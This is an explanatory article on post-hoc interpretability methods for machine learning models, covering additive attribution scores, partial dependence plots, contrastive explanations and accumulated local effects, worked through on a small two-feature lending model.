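# Explaining machine learning models without surrogate models: additive scores, partial dependence plots and contrastive attributions

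## Three ways to explain a model without building a simpler one

A machine learning model is a rule for turning inputs, called features, into an output. A computer learns the rule from examples. A lender's model might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history as features and return a risk score. Mathematically, the model is a function f that takes a list of feature values and returns a number.

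Many such functions contain millions of learned quantities, and a person who could see all of them still could not tell why one applicant scored 70 and another 20. People usually call such a model a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) applies the term both to functions too complicated for any human to understand and to functions that their owners keep secret.

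A post-hoc (after-the-fact) explanation describes how a trained model behaves without changing it. The alternative is transparency, which Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, locates in the model's parts, such as its parameters. Post-hoc explanations can be local or global. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define a local method very broadly, as a procedure that takes a function and one input and returns an explanation whose form depends on the method. A global explanation covers the whole model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) gives the example of a partial dependence plot, which is a curve of average predictions.

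*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two uses of these explanation methods. One is to understand the trained model, whether or not it is right. The other is to use the model to learn how the features relate to the real outcome. The second use needs extra assumptions, because an explanation can describe a model faithfully even when the model gets that relationship wrong.

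The most familiar way to explain a black box after the fact is to build a second, simpler model, called a surrogate. An analyst fits the surrogate, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of features, to the black box's outputs, either everywhere or near one case, and people then study the surrogate instead. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, measure a surrogate's quality by fidelity, which is how accurately it predicts the black box's outputs. According to Rudin, this is what "explanation" most commonly means in the field, and such an explanation can never be perfect because a surrogate that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary.

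Three other forms of explanation don't require a simpler model that imitates the original. Additive scores divide a prediction among the features, partial dependence plots show average predictions as a curve, and contrastive attributions explain why one outcome occurred and not another.

### A model small enough to check by hand

All three are easier to see on a model with nothing hidden in it. Take two yes/no features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let

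f = 10·x1 + 20·x2 + 40·x1·x2.

The function f could be, for example, a lender's risk score, with x1 indicating a missed payment and x2 a second loan. It has only four possible outputs. How often each occurs depends on who applies, so here are two applicant populations for the same model.

| x1 | x2 | f | Share of applicants, case A | Share of applicants, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
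| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 70 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| | | Mean prediction | 25 | 31 |

In both cases, half the population has a missed payment and half has a second loan. The two features are independent in case A, but in case B most people with a missed payment also have a second loan. The function is useful here because it has only four outputs, so anyone can check an explanation against all of them, even though a function this simple doesn't need one in practice.

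### Scores, curves and contrasts

An applicant in case A has both a missed payment and a second loan. The model returns 70 for this applicant, and the average applicant gets 25, which leaves 45 points to explain. Additive scores assign each feature a positive or negative number, and these numbers must sum to a stated total, here 45. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) writes this requirement as φ1 + φ2 + … = f(x) − f(x′), where φ1, φ2, … are the scores, x is the input being explained and x′ is a baseline input. In this example, the population average of 25 serves as the baseline prediction, f(x′). The scores measure how much each feature contributed to the prediction, compared with the baseline.

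The sum alone does not determine the scores, since 20 and 25 add up to 45, and so do 5 and 40. Methods therefore differ in how they split the total. The best-known rule is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which one could reveal the features. The SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) family of methods applies this rule to predictions.

A partial dependence curve shows how the whole model's average prediction changes when one feature changes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) describes the method, which sets the feature to a chosen value for everybody, leaves the other features as they are in the data, and averages the predictions. In case A, setting x1 to 0 for everyone produces predictions of 0 and 20 in equal numbers, which average 10. Setting x1 to 1 produces 10 and 70, which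 average 40. Because x1 is a yes/no feature, its curve consists of those two points, 10 and 40. The curve doesn't describe any particular applicant, since nobody in the table scores 40 and nobody's score changes by 30 when x1 changes.

Contrastive explanations start from a narrower question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, distinguishes "why did the model make this prediction?" from "why did it choose class A over class B?" Räz narrows the question in steps. "Why did this person get this prediction?" is so open that the entire history leading to the prediction could be relevant. "Why did this person get a 0 as opposed to a 1?" is narrower. "Which inputs close to this person's would have got a 1?" is narrower still, and an answer to it is a counterfactual, meaning a nearby input with a different outcome.

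Suppose the applicant in the example, who scored 70, asks why the score is not 10. In the table, an applicant with a missed payment but no second loan scores 10, so the second loan accounts for the whole difference of 60. If the same applicant asks why the score is not 20, the comparison is with an applicant who has a second loan but no missed payment, so the missed payment accounts for the whole difference of 50. Both answers are correct, but they add up to 110, so they are not shares of the 70-point prediction. Anyone who quotes one of them has to name the alternative used for comparison (the "foil", as opposed to the "fact", which is what occurred).

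As Räz argues, not all explanations are contrastive, because a sufficiently simple model may allow a direct answer to the open question. The four-row table is surely such a case.

### Where the line runs

The distinction between explanations that are models and those that are not owes much to Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. They objected that most work on explainable AI built simplified approximations of a complex model and called them explanations. They compared these approximations to models in science. Newtonian physics is good enough for much everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales, and its users do well because they know roughly where it fails. A person who receives an approximation of a lender's model usually doesn't know where the approximation fails. Approximations also involve a trade-off between how simple they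 are, how large a region of inputs they cover and how accurate they are there.

They compare these "model-based" explanations with contrastive ones, which directly offer an alternative input and the score it would have received. One can compute such an input exactly by querying the black box, so the result hardly depends on the quality of an approximation. They concede that the method returns a single alternative, which may not be one that the person cares about. An approximation is better in this respect, because its owner can use it to answer any number of "what if" questions within the region where it holds.

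Additive scores are hard to place in this scheme. Mittelstadt and colleagues count them, SHAP included, as approximations, since they regard the scores as the weights of a linear function fitted to the black box. A later scheme, in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), puts them among attribution-based explanations, which list how much each feature mattered. Its other two groups are function-based explanations, which produce an output for a given input, and example-based explanations, which consist of representative samples from the data. Subhash, Chen and colleagues point out that a list of attributions doesn't itself provide a way to predict anything. To get a prediction from it, people commonly keep the features marked as important, set the others to baseline values and run the original model again, so the black box still makes the prediction.

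The two groupings differ because the earlier one is based on how an analyst arrives at the scores and the later one on what the recipient is given. The later criterion seems more relevant to somebody who has to use an explanation. A person told that a missed payment contributed 20 points and a second loan 25 can't work out what the model returns for an applicant with only a second loan. A surrogate would let them get an answer, though perhaps a wrong one. Guidotti and colleagues make a similar distinction for curves. They classify partial dependence plots as "inspection", where the result is a picture of the model's behaviour and not a predictor.

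A surrogate is wrong wherever its output differs from the black box's. The partial dependence value of 40 is exactly right as an average, but readers may mistake it for something else, such as the effect on each applicant. Rudin has this mistake in mind when she notes that many supposed explanations are summary statistics of a model's predictions, and suggests calling them "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

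The distinction between surrogates and other explanations is not always clear, though. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) list surrogates, feature attributions and examples as separate types but add that the types overlap. LIME, a popular method, fits a small surrogate around one case and presents its weights as attribution scores. Other methods use surrogates or attributions to search for counterfactuals. Partial dependence curves can also be made into a surrogate. Selbæk and Hammer add up the curves of all the features to obtain a predictor, which takes almost no extra work because one can read a curve at any feature value. SHAP scores belong to single observations, so they must first be turned into curves.

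A more basic objection comes from the paper that introduced SHAP, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which proposes viewing any explanation of a prediction as a model itself. Its explanation model is g = φ0 + φ1·z1 + φ2·z2 + …, where each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is missing. With φ0 = 25 and two scores that sum to 45, setting both z's to 1 gives back 70. The mathematics is sound, and Günther and colleagues cite later work that treats many local methods as approximations of the black box near one point. But each z records only whether this applicant's own value is used. Another applicant's values cannot be entered into g, so it cannot stand in for f the way a decision tree can. It seems fair to call additive scores non-model-based in what they give the recipient, although an analyst may use a model to compute them.

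The term "additive index model" sounds similar to "additive score", but it refers to a class of models. *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models* (Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2018) defines such a model as a sum of smooth functions, each applied to a weighted sum of the features. An additive index model can even serve as a surrogate.

### Two averages and an interaction

Additive scores and partial dependence curves both use averages, and in case B there are two ways to compute an average. Suppose we fix x1 at 1 and let x2 vary.

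The marginal average uses the overall distribution of x2, whatever the value of x1. Half of all applicants have a second loan, so the average is 0.5·10 + 0.5·70 = 40. The conditional average uses only the applicants who have x1 = 1. Four in five of them have a second loan, so the average is 0.2·10 + 0.8·70 = 58. In symbols, the marginal average is E[f(1, X2)] and the conditional average is E[f(X1, X2) | X1 = 1], where E is the mean over the population. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) calls these two averages by far the most popular options for evaluating a model when only some of its features are given. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) prove in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that they are equal when the features are independent, as in case A, where both are 40.

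The 18-point gap in case B arises because people with a missed payment tend to have a second loan as well, not because of how the model treats a missed payment. With x1 = 0, the marginal average is 10 and the conditional average is 4, so going from 0 to 1 raises the marginal average by 30 and the conditional average by 54. But that change adds at most 50 points for any applicant in the table, so the conditional average must be attributing some of the effect of x2 to x1.

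The marginal average gives half its weight to the combination of a missed payment and no second loan, which only one applicant in ten has. This is harmless in the example because the formula holds for every row. But a trained model may have seen few or no examples of a rare combination, and Fumagalli and colleagues warn that marginal averages evaluate the model on such inputs. Liu and colleagues still prefer marginal averages because they are generally easier to interpret, though they note the argument that conditional averages can make sense when the aim is to learn about the data.

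The term 40·x1·x2 is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A missed payment adds 10 points for somebody without a second loan and 50 for somebody with one. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a person who believes a creature is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. It is unclear whether that belief depends wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings, or weakly on both, and assigning a single number to each feature gives no good way to decide.

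Even the size of an interaction depends on the baseline. Measured from the applicant with neither feature, it is the 40 in the formula. Liu and colleagues start from the mean prediction, add what each feature contributes by itself as a marginal average, and call the remainder the interaction. For the applicant with both features in case A, the mean is 25, x1 by itself adds 15 (from 25 to 40) and x2 by itself adds 20 (from 25 to 45). These sum to 60 and the model returns 70, so the interaction is 10. In case B the sum is 31 + 9 + 14 = 54, so the interaction is 16, although the model is the same. A one-feature partial dependence plot leaves out this remainder, while SHAP splits it among the features involved and merges each part with the feature's own effect.

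## Computing and reading a partial dependence plot

A graph has room for one or two inputs, and most models have many more. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, dealt with this by averaging over the inputs that don't fit. The paper is mainly about boosting, which builds a model by adding up many small decision trees, but its plots work for any black box. The definition is

PD(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

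where x_S is a value of the chosen feature, X_rest stands for all the other features, and E averages over their overall distribution. This is the marginal average from the previous section.

Nobody knows the exact distribution of the other features, so an analyst uses the n rows of a data set instead. Greenwell (2017), in *pdp*, which describes a software package for the R language, gives the procedure:

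1. Choose the values at which to compute the curve. These are the grid.
2. Copy the data and overwrite the chosen feature with the first grid value in every row.
3. Run the model on every row of the copy.
4. Average the predictions. The average is one point on the curve.
5. Repeat for each remaining grid value and plot the points.

In case A the four kinds of applicant are equally common, so a data set of four rows can represent them.

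| Applicant (x1, x2) | x1 set to 0 | x1 set to 1 | x2 set to 0 | x2 set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| (0, 1) | 20 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| (1, 1) | 20 | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| Average | 10 | 40 | 5 | 45 |

The curve for a missed payment goes from 10 to 40, as before, and the curve for a second loan goes from 5 to 45. Case B gives the same two curves, because half the applicants still have each feature and the method does not depend on how often the two features occur together.

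The table took 16 model calls, one for each combination of four rows, two features and two grid values per feature. A curve needs one call per row per grid value. Greenwell's example data cover 506 districts around Boston, where the average number of rooms per home takes 446 different values. A curve that used all of these values would need 225,676 calls.

This formula is simple enough to average by hand. Replacing x2 by its mean of 0.5 gives PD(x1) = 10·x1 + 20·0.5 + 40·x1·0.5 = 10 + 30·x1. The rise of 30 therefore depends partly on how many applicants have a second loan. If only one in ten had one, the same model would give a rise of 14. Friedman names two kinds of model for which the other features change the curve only by a constant. If f is the sum of a function of the chosen feature and a function of the rest, the curve is the first function plus a constant, and if f is the product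 of two such functions, the curve is the first function times a constant. The example is neither a sum nor a product of this kind, so its curves are only summaries of the model.

### Choices that change the picture

A partial dependence plot can hide detail, depending on where its grid points lie. By default, the widely used Python function *partial_dependence* in scikit-learn computes 100 evenly spaced points between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the feature (Debian's copy of the source code, *_partial_dependence.py*). Even spacing can put many points where there is little data. Placing the points at quantiles instead leaves equal numbers of rows between neighbouring points, and *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier advice in favour of this. Greenwell's package can also mark the deciles of the data along the axis,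 so that readers can see where the curve is based on little data.

Either grid can miss a narrow effect. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, imagine a fraud model that has learned to treat people as riskier if they leave their annual salary at a form's default value of 60,000. A thousand grid points might all miss that value. In a model built from decision trees, the prediction changes only where some tree has a split, so Wettenstein and colleagues get the complete curve by computing it only at the split thresholds. For the transaction amount in a fraud data set, 66 thresholds gave the exact step function, while 100 evenly spaced points did not.

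Many plots also shift the curve so that it varies around zero, and software may do this in more than one way. Friedman centred his plots to have a mean of zero over the data, while Wettenstein and colleagues subtract the model's mean prediction. In case A, both conventions turn 10 and 40 into −15 and +15. In case B, the curve still averages 25 but the mean prediction is 31, so the first convention gives −15 and +15 and the second gives −21 and +9. The rise is 30 under both conventions, so differences along a curve are safer to read than its height.

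For a classifier, which predicts how likely an outcome is, the analyst must also choose a scale. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review for clinical researchers, plots predicted probabilities, while Friedman plots scores that are logarithmically related to them. With two possible outcomes, the usual choice is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The choice of scale affects averages. If two patients have predicted risks of 0.5 and 0.99, their mean risk is about 0.75, but their mean log-odds correspond to a risk of 0.91. Whether features interact also depends on the scale. A feature that adds 1 to every patient's log-odds has no interactions on that scale, but it raises the first patient's risk by 0.23 and the second's by less than 0.01. Log-odds are often closer to how the model combines features, although probabilities are easier to explain to a patient.

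A partial dependence plot for two features is a surface instead of a curve, and a grid of k values for each feature has k² points. In the lending example, the surface is the table of four outputs, since no other feature remains to average over. Friedman's example is a model of the titanium content of 13,317 garnets. Its surface for gallium and zirconium shows that the prediction hardly depends on either element when the other is at its lowest, and depends on it more as the other rises. Separate curves for the two elements could not have shown this. Greenwell recommends drawing such a surface only inside the convex hull of the data, the tightest outline without dents that contains all the data points.

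Analysts can save time by averaging over fewer rows, as Friedman suggested for large data sets. The R package plotmo uses a cruder shortcut. It skips the averaging and holds every other feature at a single value, which is the median for numeric features and the first category for categorical ones. Greenwell notes that the resulting curve has the right shape if the model has no interactions. If the model has interactions, the curve can be far off. For example, if "no second loan" is the first category, a missed payment appears to add 10 points instead of 30.

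### Exact curves for tree ensembles

Tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, allow a much better shortcut. A decision tree tests one feature at each split and sends each case down the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Friedman's method works on the tree instead of the data. For each grid value, it starts at the top of the tree with a weight of 1. Where the tree splits on the chosen feature, the method follows the branch that fits the grid value. At any other split, it follows both branches and multiplies the weight by the fraction of training rows that went each way. The curve's value is the weighted sum of the numbers in the leaves it reaches.

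This is very fast, but the answer can depend on how the tree is arranged. Suppose x1 is set to 1 in the lending model for case B. If the model is written as a tree that splits on x2 first, the method weights the two branches equally, because half the rows went each way, and returns the correct marginal average of 40. If the same function is written as a tree that splits on x1 first, the method follows only the branch for a missed payment, where four rows in five have a second loan, and returns the conditional average of 58. Liu and colleagues noticed this inconsistency between trees that compute the same function. scikit-learn offers the method under the name "recursion" and, for gradient boosting, warns of a constant offset from the exact result. The error in this example is worse than a constant offset, because the second tree gives a rise of 54 from x1 = 0 to x1 = 1, while the correct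 rise is 30.

WOODELF++ computes exact partial dependence values without rerunning the model for each grid value. It treats each path from the top of a tree to a leaf as a list of conditions. For example, the path to the leaf of 70 requires x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. Setting x1 to a grid value settles the first condition for every row, so the algorithm needs only the share of rows that meet the second. Half the rows have x2 = 1, so at x1 = 1 this leaf contributes 35 and the leaf of 10 contributes 5. The total is 40 regardless of which feature the tree splits on first. The algorithm groups the rows once, by which conditions on each path they meet, and reuses the counts for every grid value. A path that doesn't mention the chosen feature adds the same amount at every grid value. Such paths drop out of centred curves, so the algorithm works with those and adds the mean prediction back at the end.

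Let k be the number of grid values, p the number of features, n the number of rows, T the number of trees, D their depth and L the number of leaves per tree. The step-by-step method takes time proportional to k·p·n·T·D, while WOODELF++ takes time proportional to n·T·L + k·T·L·D + T·L·2^D·D. The number of rows is no longer multiplied by the number of grid values, so extra grid values add almost no running time. The last term grows exponentially with depth, but this is not a problem for the shallow trees common in boosting.

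Wettenstein and colleagues timed the methods on a fraud data set with 472,432 rows and 397 features, using a model of 100 trees of depth at most 6. FastPD is the earlier exact method by Liu and colleagues.

| Task, for all features | scikit-learn, exact | FastPD | WOODELF++, without a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves with 5 grid values | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| Curves with 100 grid values | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
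| Curves at every split threshold | 59.3 minutes | 98 seconds | 11.8 seconds |
| Two-feature surfaces, 5 values each | 35 days (estimate) | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |

On a second data set, with 4.9 million rows, 100 grid values took WOODELF++ 96 seconds, FastPD 519 seconds and scikit-learn an estimated 17 hours. Friedman's approximation is also fast, taking 3.3 seconds in scikit-learn for five grid values on the fraud data. With WOODELF++, exact curves for trees now take little more time than approximate ones, but curves for a neural network still require computing every prediction.

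The same algorithm also uses partial dependence values to compute interactions, such as the 10 points left over for the applicant with both features in case A of the previous section.

### How far off a curve can be

Even an exact algorithm averages over whichever rows the analyst happens to have, and the model itself came from one particular training set. Heiß and colleagues compare the computed curve with the one that the true relationship between features and outcome would give. The expected squared error at a grid value is

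(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance.

Model bias is the systematic error of the learning method, averaged over the other features. If models of a given type tend to predict too low at some value of the plotted feature, the curve will tend to be too low there. Model variance is how much the curve would move if an analyst retrained the model on fresh data. Both matter to an analyst who wants to learn about the outcome, but neither counts as an error when the goal is only to describe the model at hand.

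The other two terms come from the averaging. Estimation bias is zero if the rows were not used to train the model. If the analyst reuses the training rows, the theory doesn't guarantee zero bias, because the model was fitted to them.

Estimation variance comes from the random selection of the rows the analyst averages over. Each point on the curve is a mean of n predictions, so if the rows are drawn independently, its variance is the variance of a single prediction divided by n. In case A, with x1 set to 1, the predictions are 10 or 70 with equal chance, so their standard deviation is 30. An average over 100 random applicants is therefore typically off by about 3 points, and an average over 10,000 by about 0.3.

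Centring removes part of this noise, or all of it if the model has no interactions. Suppose the lending model were only 10·x1 + 20·x2. Changing x1 from 0 to 1 would raise the output from 0 to 10 for an applicant without a second loan and from 20 to 30 for one with a second loan. After centring, both lines go from −5 to +5, so any sample of applicants gives the same curve. With the interaction included, one centred line goes from −5 to +5 and the other from −25 to +25, so the curve depends on the mix of applicants in the sample.

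To see how large the four terms are in practice, Heiß and colleagues ran simulations with three known formulas, among them a standard test function called Friedman1 and a physics equation for wave interference. They trained two kinds of model: a sum of smooth curves with pairwise terms, and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. They tuned one version of each properly and set up another to overfit, meaning that it followed the noise in its training data. Each data set had 1,250 or 10,000 rows, and they repeated every combination 30 times. They then computed the curves in three ways:

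- They trained on all the rows and averaged over the same rows.
- They trained on 80% of the rows and averaged over the other 20%.
- They used five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models, each on four fifths of the data, computes a curve for each on the fifth it hasn't seen, and averages the five curves.

Computing the plot from the training rows did no visible harm. For the tuned XGBoost on 10,000 rows of the formula with correlated features, the bias for one feature was 0.414 with training rows, 0.420 with held-out rows and 0.422 with cross-validation. Losing rows to a held-out set mattered more. For the tuned smooth model with 1,250 rows, the mean squared error was 0.0051 with training rows, 0.0089 with held-out rows and 0.0053 with cross-validation.

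Overfitted models gained most from cross-validation. On Friedman1 with 1,250 rows, the overfitted XGBoost had a total variance of 0.086 with training rows, 0.112 with held-out rows and 0.046 with cross-validation. Estimation accounted for 0.0029 of the variance with training rows and 0.0146 with held-out rows, a fivefold increase from using a fifth of the rows, as the 1/n rule predicts. Both were small parts of the total, so retraining the model would have changed the curve far more than drawing new rows.

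The resulting advice is to use the training data, or cross-validation if the model may be overfitted. This advice is based on formulas with few features and on two kinds of model. Cross-validation averages the curve over five models, none of which is the one a lender would use, so it is better suited to studying the outcome than to auditing one model.

### When the curve describes the world

A partial dependence curve is a causal description of the model, as Zhao (2024) points out in a talk, *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables…"*. Overwriting a feature and running the model again is an experiment, so the curve gives the average effect of that change on the model's output. It may not give the feature's effect on the real-world outcome. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, recall a system that learned that pneumonia patients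 with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care. A curve showing that asthma lowered the risk would have described the model correctly but been dangerous as medical advice.

Zhao and Hastie nevertheless argued that a partial dependence plot can sometimes be read causally. The formula for partial dependence is identical to the back-door adjustment, which Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from data without an experiment. The adjustment is valid if none of the other features is a consequence of the chosen one and if the other features block every "back-door path", which roughly means that they account for all the common causes of the chosen feature and the outcome. The model must also predict well, or its curve won't resemble the true relationship.

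Case B shows why the first condition matters. Assume that the model's risk estimates are exactly right. If second loans lead people to miss payments, and nothing else links the two, then a missed payment raises the risk by 30 points on average, as the curve indicates. If missing a payment instead leads people to take out a second loan, preventing the missed payment would also prevent some second loans. The full effect would then be the difference between the conditional averages, 58 − 4 = 54 points, and the curve would leave out the part that runs through the second loan. The data are the same either way, so telling which explanation is right requires knowledge about borrowers.

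Zhao and Hastie try this on the Boston housing data. They assume that air pollution doesn't cause any of the other recorded features, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that those features cover the common causes. Under these assumptions, the curves from three different models suggest that pollution hardly affects house prices until nitric oxides reach about 0.67 on the data's scale, where prices drop. They leave open whether pollution causes the drop or an unmeasured factor does. They also look at distance from the city's employment centres. In the raw data, homes further out are worth more, but with the other features held fixed, the model predicts higher prices for homes very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that both can be true because a central location is itself attractive but tends to come with things like crime that lower prices. They regard such curves as a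 source of hypotheses, not a replacement for a randomised experiment.

### Using a known curve to train a model

Sometimes the knowledge runs in the other direction, and an expert knows roughly what the curve should look like before anybody trains a model. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, build this into the training of a neural network. Training normally minimises the prediction error. They minimise

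(1 − λ)·(prediction error) + λ·(squared gap between the network's partial dependence and the expected curve),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the expert's knowledge. The expert may supply only the type of curve, such as a logarithm, and leave its constants for the training to find.

In one artificial problem, networks with this constraint and 50 training examples did about as well as, or better than, ordinary networks with 300. The constraint helped most outside the range of the training data. For a data set on concrete, Claes and colleagues assumed that strength grows with the logarithm of age, trained only on samples up to 15 days old, and tested on 706 older ones. Ordinary networks failed to continue the logarithmic curve. Networks constrained at evenly spaced ages, including ages without any training data, were nearly as accurate as when the training set included older samples.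 Constraining the curve only at ages that occurred in the training data helped little, and with few examples it made predictions worse.

If training has pushed a curve towards a logarithm, the plot can show that the constraint worked, but it is no longer independent evidence that strength grows that way. The constraint also adds computing time, because each check of the curve needs a prediction for every row. Claes and colleagues suggest averaging over a random subset of the rows, which keeps the estimate unbiased but makes it noisier.

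## Correlated features and interactions: when partial dependence misleads

Even an exactly computed partial dependence curve can mislead. If the plotted feature is correlated with others, the average includes the model's predictions for combinations of values that never occur. If the feature interacts with others, the curve averages effects that may differ widely between cases or even cancel out. Both problems have remedies, but the remedies have drawbacks.

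### Averages over cases that never occur

Suppose a model's features include sex and pregnancy. To plot the effect of pregnancy, partial dependence sets pregnancy to "yes" for every patient, including the men. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, use pregnant men as an example of the problem with changing one feature and leaving the rest alone. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model has to extrapolate, and its output for them depends on how its learning method behaves away from the data.

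Hooker and Mentch tried this on an artificial problem in which the outcome depends only on x1, and a second feature, x2, has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on 200 points at a time. The predictions hardly depended on x2 where there were data, but they did depend on it in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low. A tree predicts the outcome in an empty corner from training points in the same leaf, and these may resemble it in x1 or only in x2. The plots therefore suggested an effect of x2 that doesn't exist. Neural networks had a different problem, as their outputs in the corners varied greatly from one training run to the next.

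Correlated features don't distort partial dependence curves for linear regression, where each curve is a straight line whose slope is the feature's coefficient. They can distort the curves only if the model is flexible, but flexible models and correlated features very commonly occur together.

Partial dependence plots can mislead even when the model is accurate. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, drew 200 points close to the line x2 = x1, with the outcome x1 + x2² plus noise, and trained a small neural network on them. He repeated this 50 times with fresh data. The networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance in cross-validation, about as much as the noise allowed, but in many runs the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of much use.

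An extreme case makes the reason clear. Let x1 and x2 always be equal, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compare two models:

- Model A is x1·x2.
- Model B is (x1² + x2²)/2.

Both models return x² for every case that can occur, so no data could distinguish them. But the partial dependence curve for x1 is a straight line, x/2, in model A and a parabola, x²/2 + 1/6, in model B. The curves differ only because partial dependence also averages over cases that cannot occur.

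But the unseen combinations are sometimes of interest. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves et al., 2025) assumes independent inputs, which is reasonable when engineers can choose each design variable freely. *Automated Dependence Plots* (Inouye, Liu et al., 2019) notes that an auditor may want to know what a model does with rare or confusing inputs. For these purposes, the plot should include extrapolation, but it can mislead readers who take the curve as a description of ordinary cases.

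The conditional average, an obvious alternative to partial dependence, uses only cases that actually have the chosen feature value, but it mixes the features' effects, as in case B of the lending example. In model A, it gives x² for both x1 and x2, so each feature gets credit for their combined effect. Apley found the same with a decision tree trained on x1 + x2² without noise. The two conditional curves nearly coincided, although the true effect of x1 is linear and that of x2 is quadratic.

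### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative is to average changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. The resulting curve shows accumulated local effects, or ALE. An analyst computes it as follows:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of rows in each.
2. For every row in an interval, run the model with the feature set to the interval's lower edge and again with it set to the upper edge. Leave the other features as they are, and take the difference.
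3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains the value of interest.
5. Shift the whole curve so that it averages zero over the data.

With four intervals for x1 in model A, each step raises x1 by 0.25. This raises x1·x2 by 0.25·x2, so the average difference is a quarter of the average x2.

| Interval of x1 | Average x2 in the interval | Average difference | Accumulated effect |
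|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.156 | 0.281 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 | 0.219 | 0.500 |

The last column equals x²/2 at the upper edge of each interval. As the intervals shrink, the sum becomes an integral,

ALE(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x1 | x1 = z] dz, from z = 0 to z = x,

where ∂f/∂x1 is the rate at which the prediction changes with x1. For model A this rate is x2, which equals z for the cases at x1 = z, so the integral is x²/2.

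By symmetry, x2 has the same curve. The three kinds of curve, before any shift, compare as follows:

| Method | Curve for each feature | Sum of the two curves |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | x/2 | x |
| Conditional average | x² | 2x² |
| ALE | x²/2 | x² |

When x1 = x2 = x, the model's output is x². The ALE curves add up to x², but the partial dependence curves add up to a straight line, which cannot match x² even after adding a constant. The ALE curves add up to x² because they divide the path from (0, 0) to (x, x) into many small steps, and each curve sums the part of each step's change in output that is due to one feature.

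Taking differences within a row separates the features' effects. The row has the same x2 at both edges of the interval, so anything that x2 contributes by itself cancels. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, ALE recovers each function up to a constant, however correlated the features are.

Model B also has an ALE curve of x²/2 for each feature, so the two models, which cannot be distinguished using any data, now get the same plot. But ALE still depends partly on unseen cases. A model that returns x1² also fits the data perfectly, but its ALE curve is x² for x1 and flat for x2. This happens because even a small step in x1 alone leaves the line x1 = x2, where all the data lie.

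ALE also takes little computation. It requires two model calls per row, however many intervals there are, whereas a partial dependence curve with 50 grid points requires 50.

### Where ALE runs into trouble

Wide intervals blur the ALE curve, an error that Heiß and colleagues call discretization bias, while narrow ones contain few rows. With 1,000 rows and 50 intervals, each average uses 20 rows, whereas every point of a partial dependence curve uses all 1,000. ALE is therefore much more sensitive to the size of the data set. An error in one interval also affects every later part of the sum.

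Wide intervals can bring extrapolation back, because ALE moves each row to both edges of its interval, and an edge may lie outside the data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) includes restricted designs for ALE among its three remedies for extrapolation.

A yes/no feature cannot be divided into small steps. In case B of the lending example, the only step for a missed payment goes from 0 to 1, and the average difference over that step includes every applicant. Half of them have a second loan, so the average is 0.5·10 + 0.5·50 = 30. This equals the rise in the partial dependence curve and gives rare combinations the same weight as that curve does.

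Interactions make ALE curves hard to interpret over wide ranges of a feature. The curve for x1 in model A rises by 0.5 between 0 and 1. But raising x1 from 0 to 1 would raise the prediction by 1 for a case with x2 = 1 and would not change it for a case with x2 = 0. The lower part of the curve comes from cases where both features are low and the upper part from cases where both are high, so the whole curve does not show how the prediction would change for any single case.

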